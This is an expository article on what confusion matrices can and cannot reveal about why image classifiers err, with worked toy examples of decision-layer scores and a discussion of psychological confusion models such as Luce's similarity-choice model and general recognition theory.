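# What a confusion matrix can and cannot say about why an image classifier errs

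## What does a confusion matrix record, and what does it leave out?

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a classifier's labels for a set of test items with the correct labels. Each row stands for a true class, each column for a predicted class, and each cell holds the number of items with that combination. Machine learning researchers adopted the table from studies of how people hear and mishear sounds. It is now a standard tool for examining the mistakes of an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list.

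A confusion matrix shows which classes an image classifier mixes up, but not why. A network may classify pictures labelled "cat" as dogs because it relies on a feature that both animals have, because it uses the sofa behind the animal as evidence, because it tends to predict "dog" whatever the picture shows, or because the test labels are wrong. All four faults add to the same cell, since the matrix counts only how often each test label is paired with each predicted label.

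### From picture to label

Most current image classifiers are neural networks. A network passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Near the end, the network has turned the picture into a list of activations, which are numbers for how strongly it responds to each feature. A feature is a pattern such as a texture, a body part or a background. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) splits a network into a "deep feature extractor" and a linear "decision layer". In a standard ResNet-50, a common network design, the decision layer combines 2,048 features for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

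The decision layer does simple arithmetic. For every class it has one weight per feature and one bias, a constant that it adds whatever the picture shows. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, write the score of class $c$ for a picture $x$ as

$$F_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j W_{cj}\, z_j(x)$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, $W_{cj}$ is the weight that links this feature to class $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias. The class with the highest score (also known as a logit) is the prediction. Only differences between scores matter for the outcome, so class $a$ beats class $b$ when

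$$(b_a - b_b) + \sum_j (W_{aj} - W_{bj})\, z_j(x) > 0.$$

Take an invented network with three classes (cat, dog, fox) and three features, and give it a picture of a fox on a lawn.

| | Activation | Weight for dog | Weight for fox | Adds to dog | Adds to fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed muzzle | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Reddish fur | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Lawn | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
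| Bias | | | | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | | | **5.1** | **5.0** |

Dog wins by 0.1, with cat far behind. The muzzle and fur together favour fox by 1.5, the lawn favours dog by 1.4, and the biases favour dog by 0.2. Fox would win without the lawn, and it would also win if the two biases were equal. So even when every number is known, there is more than one answer to what caused this error.

### Counting the labels

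Suppose the test set has twelve pictures, and the fox on the lawn is number 10.

| Picture | True class | Cat score | Dog score | Fox score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 6.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 5.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 | cat |
| 4 | cat | 7.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | cat |
| 5 | cat | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | dog |
| 6 | dog | 1.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 | dog |
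| 8 | dog | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | cat |
| 9 | dog | 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 | fox |
| 10 | fox | 0.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | dog |
| 11 | fox | 3.8 | 6.4 | 1.2 | dog |
| 12 | fox | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | fox |

A confusion matrix counts the pictures with each combination of true and predicted class, but it does not keep the picture numbers or the scores.

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted fox | Total |
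|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Fox | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each row shows how the network labelled the images of one true class. Of three foxes, it labelled one correctly and two as dogs. Each column shows the true classes of the images that received one label. The network labelled five images "dog" and was right about two of them. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the correct predictions. Every other cell counts one kind of error in one direction, so the two foxes labelled as dogs are counted separately from the one dog labelled as a fox.

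scikit-learn's *confusion_matrix*, a function in a popular Python library, uses this layout. Others turn it round. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), which reprints the international standard ISO/IEC TS 4213, puts the true classes in the columns, so it pays to check the axes before reading a published matrix.

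Three common measures can be calculated from the table. Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of pictures, here 7/12 or 58%. Recall is calculated from a row. Of the pictures that show a dog, the network labelled 2/4 or 50% correctly. Precision is calculated from a column. Of the pictures that the network labelled dog, 2/5 or 40% showed one.

### Why the mix of classes matters

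Raw counts depend on how many pictures of each class the test set happens to contain. The usual remedy is to divide each cell by its row total. In the notation of *Which Anatomy Matters Under Limited Labels?* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction,

$$\widetilde{C}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

is the share of class $i$ that the classifier assigned to class $j$. Each row then sums to one, and recall sits on the diagonal.

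The Bureau of Indian Standards gives a worked matrix with very unequal classes, which shows how much dividing the counts by their row totals can change how a matrix looks. In the version below, the rows are the true classes and the row shares are in brackets.

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 (91.7%) | 23 (5.3%) | 13 (3.0%) | 436 |
| B | 150 (3.5%) | 3,800 (88.3%) | 355 (8.2%) | 4,305 |
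| C | 14 (6.3%) | 144 (64.6%) | 65 (29.1%) | 223 |

Accuracy is 85.9%, slightly below the 86.7% that a program would get by answering B every time. The largest error by count is B labelled as C, with 355 cases. The largest by share of the true class is C labelled as B, which happens to almost two thirds of class C. Someone looking for the worst confusion would start in a different cell depending on whether the matrix showed counts or shares.

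If the same classifier were run on a new test set with equal numbers of A, B and C, and the row shares stayed the same, accuracy would fall to 69.7%. The precision of class C would rise from 15% to 72%, because misclassified B pictures would make up less of its column. The standard advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and precision needs the same care. Row shares are safer, but they will also change if the new pictures of a class are harder than the old ones.

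### What the counts are good for

In *NEO* (2022), Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues surveyed 20 people at Apple who work on classification. Fourteen gave model evaluation as their main reason for using confusion matrices, and seven said the matrix helps them find patterns of error when debugging. If most of a network's mistakes fall in three cells out of ninety, a developer can start with those three without knowing what caused the mistakes.

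The matrix can also show differences between models that have nearly the same overall score. *Iterative Misclassification Error Training (IMET)* (2025) compares ways of training a classifier on 1,000 test images of the retina. The version trained with equal numbers per class got 760 right and the one trained with weighted sampling got 754, a difference too small to mean much. But a clinic would have good reason to prefer one over the other, because they made different errors. The equal-class version mislabelled 142 images with drusen (deposits under the retina) and 43 normal ones, while the weighted version mislabelled 81 with drusen and 97 normal ones.

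The choice depends on how serious each mistake is. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image analysis, gives the example of a missed case that is five times as serious as a false alarm. If every cell has a weight for seriousness, one can multiply each count by its weight and add up the results. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) points out that common classification metrics ignore such differences and penalise a severe disease graded as mild no more than a near miss. The full matrix is more useful here than its row totals because it lists each kind of mistake separately. A patient whose drusen image is labelled normal may be sent home, and one whose image is labelled as another eye disease probably will not be, but both mistakes count towards the 142.

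### What one count per picture throws away

In the small example, pictures 10 and 11 are both foxes that the network labelled dog. The matrix records them only as a count of 2, so identifying the pictures requires a separate list. *MLMC* (2025), which deals with classifiers that give several labels to each item, makes the same criticism of measures computed label by label. These measures separate predictions from the items, so two classifiers can label the same items differently and still score similarly.

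The matrix also omits how close the scores were. In picture 10, dog beat fox by 0.1, and a small adjustment to the lawn weight would correct the error. In picture 11, dog beat fox by 5.2 and cat came second, so ruling out "dog" would have produced another wrong label. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025), which describes a system for sorting images of document pages, offers a partial remedy by drawing one matrix for the top prediction and another for the top three. This recovers some information about the lower-ranked classes, but not how much they lost by.

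A confusion matrix does not record the network's activations, and this is its most important omission for explaining errors. Only a few activations may be relevant to a given prediction. Geng and colleagues started from the biases and added features one at a time, in decreasing order of contribution to the predicted class, until the running scores gave the network's own prediction. For the median picture this took one feature in a ResNet-50, and three, four and seven in three other networks. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise reports that a small subset of the decision layer's weights commonly dominates a prediction. So there is often a short list of features to examine for each error.

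A confusion matrix doesn't record why errors occurred, so any explanation must draw on something else. *MLHNet-Lung*, a study of a lung scan classifier, reports a test matrix in which the network classified ten images of squamous cell carcinoma as adenocarcinoma and ten more as large cell carcinoma. The paper attributes these errors to similarities in how the cancers appear on the scans, including the shape of the lesions and the surrounding anatomy. That may well be right, but the counts would look the same if the network had relied on a quirk of one hospital's scanner, or if some of the recorded diagnoses were wrong.

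### Better displays of the same counts

Much work on confusion matrices aims to make them easier to read. A good classifier puts nearly all its counts on the diagonal, and these large numbers make the errors hard to see in any colour scale. Görtler and colleagues built Neo, an interactive display that can leave the diagonal out of the colouring and mark empty cells separately. It also handles labels that a flat table cannot. If a system predicts both a fruit (apple, orange, lemon) and a taste (sweet, sour, tangy), there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations of true and predicted labels. Neo treats the counts as a probability distribution over these combinations, so a user can look at taste errors for apples only, add up over all tastes, or nest one label inside the other.

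Neo can also fold related classes together, so that oranges and lemons become citrus. Folding makes a table of 1,000 classes manageable, but an orange labelled lemon then counts as correct. Neo's display of an ImageNet classifier's results on 50,000 validation images showed a group of shore scenes with 88% accuracy, lower than its neighbours. The network confused lakeside with seaside, as one might expect, but it also confused both with sandbar and promontory. Someone checking only the shore group would have missed the confusion with sandbar and promontory, because those classes are in a different branch of the class tree.

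A single matrix also doesn't show how errors change during training. *ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) replaces the number in each cell with a strip or curve that tracks the count over time, and lets users overlay several models or test sets. In one example, the same network was run on the original test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a newer one, CIFAR-10.1. Confusion between cars and trucks was about twice as high on the newer set and stayed higher throughout training, while confusion between other pairs of classes hardly differed between the two sets. Since the network was the same, the difference has to come from the test pictures, but the curves don't show what about those cars and trucks caused it. In another example, training failed after about ten passes through a set of clothing pictures, and the display traced much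 of the drop in accuracy to rising confusion among sneakers, sandals and ankle boots.

ConfusionFlow and Neo need only the true labels and the classifier's outputs, so they work with any kind of model but cannot show image features or backgrounds. Hinterreiter and colleagues presented ConfusionFlow as one step in a longer analysis and were planning a companion tool, InstanceFlow, to follow individual images through training. Some of the practitioners Görtler and colleagues surveyed wanted to inspect individual items from a cell, but the team left that for future work on Neo.

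## Can two classifiers have the same confusion matrix for different reasons?

Researchers often explain a high count between two classes by saying that the classes look alike. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) tested two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing with 1,000 test pictures in each of ten classes. One, based on the VGG16 design, labelled 104 shirts as T-shirts, 52 as pullovers and 38 as coats. It also labelled 62 T-shirts as shirts. The paper attributes these errors to "substantial visual similarity" among the garments.

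Shirts look like T-shirts, but we can conclude that this likeness caused the 104 errors only if nothing else could have caused them. The network labelled 104 shirts as T-shirts but only 62 T-shirts as shirts, which suggests that something else was at work. Both classes have the same number of test pictures, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Likeness is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the errors run mostly one way. The network might lean towards "T-shirt", or shirts might be the more varied class, with more borderline examples. Formal models of confusion try to split such counts into similarity and bias, but they require further assumptions.

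Lapin, Bokhan and Parzhyn (2025), in *Few-Shot Learning of a Graph-Based Neural Network Model Without Backpropagation*, draw a similar conclusion about handwritten digits. Their program traces the outline of a digit and compares it, as a graph of lines and corners, with stored patterns. It labelled 118 sevens as ones but did not confuse sevens with sixes, which they call "powerful evidence" that it classifies digits by shape. A program that compared raw pixels with an average picture of each digit would probably make the same mistakes. Still, the conclusion is safer here than for the clothing networks, because this program discards texture and shading, leaving little except shape.

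Even so, similarity doesn't explain why the errors went mostly one way. The program labelled 152 twos as threes but only 28 threes as twos, from test sets of nearly equal size. Yet its stored pattern for a three has the same number of lines, corners and end points as one of its two patterns for a two. Lapin and his co-authors suspect that five or six training examples were too few to cover the ways people write a two.

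### Three classifiers with one matrix

An invented example shows how different the causes behind one matrix can be. A test set has 100 pictures each of classes A, B and C, and three classifiers all produce this result:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Every feature is either on or off, so a class score is the bias plus the weights of the features that are on. The classifiers differ in which features they use and how heavily they weight them.

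| | Classifier 1: common appearance | Classifier 2: background | Classifier 3: default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature s | on in all A and B pictures; adds 2 to A and 2 to B | not used | not used |
| Mark a | on in 80 A pictures; adds 1 to A | on in all A pictures; adds 2 to A | on in 80 A pictures; adds 2 to A |
| Mark b | on in all B pictures; adds 1 to B | on in all B pictures; adds 2 to B | on in all B pictures; adds 2 to B |
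| Mark c | on in all C pictures; adds 3 to C | on in all C pictures; adds 3 to C | on in all C pictures; adds 3 to C |
| Background k | not used | on in all B pictures and 20 A pictures; adds 3 to B | not used |
| Bias of A, B, C | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 |

Adding up gives the scores below, in the order A / B / C.

| Pictures | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
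| 80 of class A | **3** / 2.5 / 1 | **2** / 0 / 0 | **2.5** / 1 / 0 |
| 20 of class A | 2 / **2.5** / 1 | 2 / **3** / 0 | 0.5 / **1** / 0 |
| 100 of class B | 2 / **3.5** / 1 | 0 / **5** / 0 | 0.5 / **3** / 0 |
| 100 of class C | 0 / 0.5 / **4** | 0 / 0 / **3** | 0.5 / 1 / **3** |

The second row of scores is for the 20 errors. In classifier 1, these pictures have the appearance that A and B share but lack mark a, so the picture adds equally to both scores and B scores higher because its bias is larger. In classifier 2, the pictures show mark a, which adds 2 to A's score, but the background adds 3 to B's. In classifier 3, the network finds none of its features in the pictures, so the scores are just the biases, and B has the largest.

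### What removes the errors, and what moves them

The classifiers come apart when something changes. This table shows the label that each gives to the 20 pictures after one change.

| Change | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B |
| Remove s | C | B | B |
| Remove k | B | A | B |
| Lower B's bias by 1 | A | tie between A and B | A |
| Lower B's bias by 1.2 | A | A | A |

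Removing s from classifier 1 makes it worse instead of correcting its errors, because common appearance kept all 100 pictures of class A away from C. The 20 misclassified pictures now score 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, so they move from column B to column C. For the other 80, A and C now tie at 1. Removing k from classifier 2 corrects all 20 errors without causing new ones. Lowering B's bias by 1 to 0 in classifier 3 does the same, because A's bias of 0.5 is then the highest score.

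The last row shows that a change can correct errors without revealing their cause. Lowering B's bias by 1.2 corrects all 20 errors in each classifier and creates no new ones. A developer who tried this and saw a perfect matrix might conclude that a bias towards B had caused the errors. That would be right for classifier 3, partly right for classifier 1, where the bias broke a tie, and wrong for classifier 2, which had equal biases from the start. Classifier 2 would also still depend on the background after the change. If something hid mark a in a picture with background k, the scores would be 0 for A and 1.8 for B.

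These tests are easy to run on a toy model but require more care on a real network, because removing a background or a feature usually changes other things as well.

### Two meanings of "shared feature"

People who say that a network confuses two classes because of shared features can mean either of two things, and the example contains both. Feature s adds 2 to the scores of both A and B, which puts them well ahead of C but can't tip a picture from one to the other. Background k appears in pictures of both classes but adds 3 to B's score and nothing to A's, so it can flip the label by itself.

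Many features support two classes but favour one of them. In the earlier example of the fox on the lawn, the pointed muzzle added 2.0 to dog and 2.4 to fox. The shared 2.0 cancels when the two scores are compared, leaving 0.4 in favour of fox. The muzzle is therefore part of why the network gives both dog and fox high scores, and it is also weak evidence for fox, the right answer.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, found both kinds of evidence in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They broke the network's late activations for each class into ten "concepts", recurring patterns that people can inspect through example image patches, and calculated how much each concept added to the scores of two competing classes. Several important concepts raised the scores of both beagle and English foxhound, which the network often confuses, so their effects partly cancelled.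 Visser and colleagues read these as general evidence for a dog or hound. Another concept, also taken from beagle pictures, favoured foxhound. A list of the concepts that matter for "beagle" would have included it without showing that it counted against beagle in this comparison.

When they compared beagle with Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses less, more of the same concepts raised the beagle score while barely affecting the ridgeback score. This fits the idea that hard pairs share much evidence and have little that separates them. The team also tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes, and removing the two top-ranked concepts changed the gap between the scores more than removing two at random. The breakdown into concepts loses some information, so they trust the order and direction of the effects more than the exact sizes. The beagle averages come from pictures that the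 network labelled as beagles, so they describe how it chooses between the two breeds in general. The network may have mislabelled an individual beagle as a foxhound for another reason.

*CASE* (2025), a method for showing which parts of an image support a class, applies the same distinction. It uses the confusion matrix to select the classes that the network most often confuses with the class of interest, but takes its evidence from the network's activations. It works out how the scores of the selected classes respond to the activations, averages the result, and subtracts whatever the class of interest has in common with this average.

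### Many networks for each matrix

A ten-class matrix with 1,000 pictures in every row contains 90 free counts, since the last count in each row follows from the other nine. The VGG16-based network that Ruijs and colleagues tested has 90,312,274 trainable parameters, about a million for every free count. Some differences between parameter settings are trivial, such as adding 5 to all the biases, which changes no prediction. Others change how the network works without changing the counts. In classifier 1, B's bias could be any number between 0 and 1 without changing the matrix.

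Sometimes even a full list of predictions isn't enough to tell why a network errs. Suppose every picture in a test set has the same white backdrop, and the network treats white backdrops as evidence for B. The backdrop then adds the same amount to B's score every time, as a bias would. Telling the backdrop's effect from a bias would require pictures with a different backdrop.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, showed that trained networks can give the same answers while differing inside. They trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so they would all have the same error-free confusion matrix on the same test. The researchers then copied the activations of chosen units from one input to another to find the smallest group of units that carried the answer at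 least 90% of the time. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining one.

He and colleagues also built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give the same outputs with the same probabilities when someone sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay. They proved that no number of such trials can tell the two apart. However, recording a single unit inside the network gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials.

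Looking inside a network doesn't always produce one answer, though. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many parts of this network computed the function perfectly by themselves, and each could be interpreted in more than one way. An internal measurement helps to choose between competing explanations only if they predict different values for it.

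The evidence from image classifiers is less exact but closer to the clothing example. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on Fashion-MNIST, varying only random choices such as the starting weights. Average accuracy was about 93% in every pool, and most networks were within a few tenths of a percentage point of it. Yet for some of the test pictures, typically below 20%, at least two networks gave different labels. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the share rose to about half. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore make errors on different pictures.

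Apicella and colleagues then took pictures on which two networks agreed and compared maps of the pixels that mattered most to each network. The maps often differed. The researchers call this "decision-basis multiplicity", meaning that the networks give the same label based on different evidence. They warn that this does not prove the networks work differently, because different mapping methods can also disagree about a single network, so some of the variation may come from the method.

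Classifiers 2 and 3 also have real counterparts. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) point out that a network can do equally well on a dataset by recognising objects from their shape or from their usual background. To study this, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, whose position indicated the class. Networks trained with the box lost much of their accuracy when the researchers placed it at random, while networks trained without it were unaffected.

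Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023) found something like classifier 3 when they gave networks pictures unlike those in training, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. Activations in the later layers shrank, so biases contributed more to the output. The outputs moved towards a "backup default output", close to the best prediction based only on how common each class was in training. If all classes were equally common, this default gives them nearly equal scores, and a small difference in bias can decide the label. The effect grew as pictures became less familiar, so it explains errors on unusual pictures better than errors on ordinary ones.

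### How good a guess is similarity?

A high count may still make it likely that two classes look alike, but how likely depends on how often other causes produce high counts. Imagine 1,000 pairs of classes, of which 100 look alike, and suppose 80 of those 100 have a high count. If other causes produce a high count in 5% of the remaining 900 pairs, that adds 45 more, and 80 of the 125 pairs with high counts (64%) look alike. If other causes produce a high count in 20% of the remaining pairs, that adds 180, and the share falls to 31%. A given pair could have the same count in both situations. In some pairs that look alike, something else will still cause the errors, as it would for A and B in classifier 2 if they looked alike.

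For the clothing pictures, similarity is a good guess. The dataset's makers centred each garment and left out pictures with unsuitable backgrounds, so a background cue is unlikely. The other network in the study, GoogLeNet, has a different design and also labelled many shirts as T-shirts (112), so a quirk in one decision layer is a less convincing explanation. But both networks learned from the same labelled pictures, so their agreement doesn't rule out mistakes in the labels.

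Similarity is a much weaker explanation for confusions in photographs of everyday scenes. In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) studied networks that list several objects in one photograph. In their better ResNet-50, the class most confused with "person" was "car", followed by "chair". Neither looks much like a person, but about 70% of the photographs with a car also have a person in them. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) reports confusion between flatfish and man, perhaps because many of the fish photographs also show the angler.

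Amjad and colleagues suggest that concepts inside the network could show whether a confusion comes from visual similarity, dataset bias or how the network represents the classes. They compared a good and a poor version of each of two networks. For "person", the concepts in the good versions were more distinct (0.76 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.48 and 0.43) and the confusion scores were lower (0.09 and 0.12, against 0.26 and 0.28). But they compared only four versions in all, and the poor ones were worse on every measure of performance, so we can't use these numbers to separate one cause from another.

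In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2016), Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues showed people pictures from five classes for 25 milliseconds each. Most of the errors were between ships and airplanes, "probably" because of their similar shapes, they wrote, since both have long bodies with sails or wings. When the objects had natural backgrounds, three of the eight networks they tested spread their errors over the classes much as people did. Kheradpisheh and colleagues noted that an analysis of errors gives no information about internal representations. They didn't conclude from the similar errors that these networks represented the objects as people do, and went on to compare the networks' activations for pairs of images.

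## What must be assumed to infer causes from confusion counts?

Psychologists used confusion matrices to study human errors long before image classifiers existed. They couldn't observe what a listener had heard or how she had chosen an answer, so they made assumptions that let them infer both from the counts.

### Sounds with a known description

In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) studied how people mishear 16 consonants. Five women took turns reading nonsense syllables such as "pa" and "ta" over a line with noise or a filter, while the other four wrote down a consonant for every syllable, guessing if necessary. This gave 4,000 answers in each of 17 conditions.

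Miller and Nicely took their description of the sounds from phonetics. They used five features: voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate), nasality, affrication (a hissing friction noise), duration, and the place in the mouth where the speaker narrows the air passage. In this scheme p and b differ only in voicing, while p and t differ only in place. A smaller test with six consonants in heavy noise produced this matrix:

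| Spoken | Heard b | Heard d | Heard g | Heard p | Heard t | Heard k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 217 | 45 | 26 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| d | 47 | 200 | 117 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| g | 45 | 147 | 94 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| p | 14 | 10 | 2 | 117 | 58 | 115 |
| t | 8 | 4 | 6 | 74 | 101 | 103 |
| k | 5 | 8 | 4 | 105 | 109 | 153 |

The listeners got 882 of 2,000 consonants right, or 44%. They nearly always heard the voicing but often missed the place of articulation. If we score only voicing, so that "t" for p counts as correct because both are voiceless, they got 1,873 right, or 94%, where guessing would give about 50%. If we score only place, so that "b" for p counts as correct, they got 929 right, or 46%, where guessing would give about 33%.

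Miller and Nicely also tested the features in a way that didn't depend on the matrix. Filtering out frequencies above 1,000 hertz effectively removed place and duration, leaving only five distinguishable groups of consonants. So they rewrote sentences using one consonant for each group and read them aloud. Over a good line, the speaker seemed to have a marked dialect or a speech defect, but through the filter, the altered speech sounded just like normal speech. This is better evidence than the feature scores, because listeners would have noticed the substitutions if the filter had let through enough information about place.

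Even here the features don't fully explain the errors. Miller and Nicely point out that voiced and voiceless consonants differ in several ways, including loudness and breathiness, so a voicing score of 94% doesn't show which of these the listeners relied on. The scores also depend on the experiment. Lovitt and Allen, in *50 Years Late*, repeated part of the study in 2005 and found that the amount of information that got through for each feature differed significantly from the original results. Allen, in *Consonant recognition and the articulation index*, found that a single matrix doesn't reliably define the groups of similar sounds, and that tracking each cell as the noise level changes shows them more clearly.

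Natural photographs don't come with a list of features like this. A researcher could tag each class with "has fur" or "has four legs" and score a network's errors by tag. But if the network confuses furry animals with one another, the cause could be fur or anything that tends to appear with it, such as a sofa in the background. Class tags also can't record details of individual pictures, such as the lawn behind a particular fox.

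### Splitting a count into similarity and bias

Another approach needs no list of features. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce developed the similarity-choice model, which Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, sets out in this form:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{\beta_j\, \eta_{ij}}{\sum_k \beta_k\, \eta_{ik}}$$

This is the probability of answering $j$ when the true class is $i$. The similarity $\eta_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1, equals 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same class, and is the same in both directions. The response bias $\beta_j$ is a tendency to answer $j$ whatever the stimulus.

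Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a fifth of the A items are classified as B. The model can produce this error rate with or without a bias.

| | Similarity of A and B | Bias of B relative to A | A answered B | B answered A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias towards B | 0.125 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.059 |

With no bias, the probability is 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2. If B has twice the bias of A, half the similarity gives the same result, because 2 × 0.125 is also 0.25. The cell for A answered B can't tell these cases apart, but the reverse cell can. Dividing each kind of error by the correct answers in its row gives

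$$\frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(A \mid A)} = \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}\,\eta, \qquad \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(B \mid B)} = \frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}\,\eta.$$

The biases cancel when we multiply these two ratios, which leaves

$$\eta^2 = \frac{P(B \mid A)\, P(A \mid B)}{P(A \mid A)\, P(B \mid B)}.$$

In the biased case, the product of the two ratios is (0.2/0.8) × (0.059/0.941), or 0.0156, and its square root is 0.125. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 4, which is the square of the relative bias. The same steps work with more than two classes.

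They also work on the consonants. Listeners heard g as "d" 147 times and correctly as "g" only 94 times, while they heard d as "g" 117 times and correctly 200 times. In the model, the two sounds have a similarity of 0.96 in this noise, and the bias towards "d" is about 1.6 times the bias towards "g". These values are more informative than saying that people confuse d and g, but we can't tell from a similarity of 0.96 what makes the sounds alike. Two classes of pictures could have the same similarity because the animals' muzzles look alike or because both classes include pictures with a sofa.

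### When can the counts test the model?

With two classes, the matrix has two free cells and the model has two free parameters, a similarity and a bias. Almost any pattern of errors therefore fits, and the fit gives values for both parameters even if the errors have nothing to do with either. Larger matrices can test the model. A ten-class matrix has 90 free cells, and the model has 45 similarities and 9 free biases, which leaves 36 conditions that the counts have to meet.

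These conditions concern loops of three classes. If the model holds, the expected error counts from p to t, t to k and k to p should have the same product as those in the opposite direction. Statisticians call this property quasi-symmetry. In the consonant table the products are 58 × 103 × 105 = 627,270 and 115 × 109 × 74 = 927,590, but chance could produce this gap with counts of this size. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested ten published matrices and found systematic violations of quasi-symmetry, so the model can't be taken for granted even for people.

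A good fit wouldn't establish the cause of the errors either. Nosofsky reanalysed an experiment by Diana Kornbrot in which two people identified eight sounds by loudness. Kornbrot had compared the choice model, which fitted badly, with an older model by Louis Thurstone, in which each sound produces a noisy value on a scale and the listener divides the scale into intervals. Nosofsky changed only how similarity falls with distance in the choice model, from $e^{-d}$ to $e^{-d^2}$. In the condition without special payoffs, the misfit fell from 56.9 to 35.0 for one person and from 52.6 to 26.9 for the other, slightly below the best results for Thurstone's model, 36.7 and 29.1. Two different accounts of how the listeners chose their answers now fitted about equally well.

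Changing the experiment can help distinguish models that fit the same data similarly well. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* reports that a version of Luce's rule and a model in Thurstone's tradition can make very similar predictions. But when the researchers varied the number of possible answers in memory tasks, the parameter in Luce's rule changed, while the corresponding one in the other model stayed stable.

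### Perception or decision?

General recognition theory extends Thurstone's idea to stimuli that vary in two or more ways. *Testing separability and independence of perceptual dimensions with general recognition theory* (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) explains it with faces that are male or female and happy or sad. Each time a person sees a face, it produces a percept, which is a point on a plane with one axis for expression and another for gender. The same face produces a slightly different point each time, so repeated viewings form a cloud. The person divides the plane into regions with decision bounds and answers according to where the point falls.

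Suppose someone says "happy" more often for female faces. Female faces may look happier to them, so the clouds for female faces lie further towards the happy end. The theory calls this a failure of perceptual separability. Or male and female faces may look equally happy to them, but they accept weaker signs of happiness before calling a female face happy. The bound between "happy" and "sad" is then tilted, which is a failure of decisional separability.

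Silbert and Thomas proved in 2013 that the matrix may not be enough to tell these explanations apart. *Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences* (Silbert and Thomas, 2016) restates the proof. The proof covers the most common design, with two levels on each of two dimensions, and assumes bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds and straight bounds.

Suppose $x$ runs from sad to happy and $y$ from male to female, with zero in the middle of each. In the decisional version, every cloud is round with a spread of 1, and the person answers "happy" when $x + 0.5y$ is above zero, so the more female a face looks, the less happy it has to look to get that answer. If we then move every point sideways by half its $y$ value, the new $x$ is the old $x + 0.5y$. This shear makes the tilted bound vertical and moves the clouds.

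| Face shown | Centre of cloud, decisional version | Centre of cloud, perceptual version | Answered "happy" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy female | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 91% |
| Happy male | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) | 67% |
| Sad female | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 33% |
| Sad male | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1) | 9% |
| Rule for "happy" | $x + 0.5y > 0$ | $x > 0$ | |

In the perceptual version, the person applies the same standard to everyone, but female faces look happier. The shear also slants the clouds, but it moves the points and the bound together, so no point crosses the bound. It leaves $y$ unchanged, so the gender answers don't change either. All 16 cells of the matrix are therefore the same in both versions.

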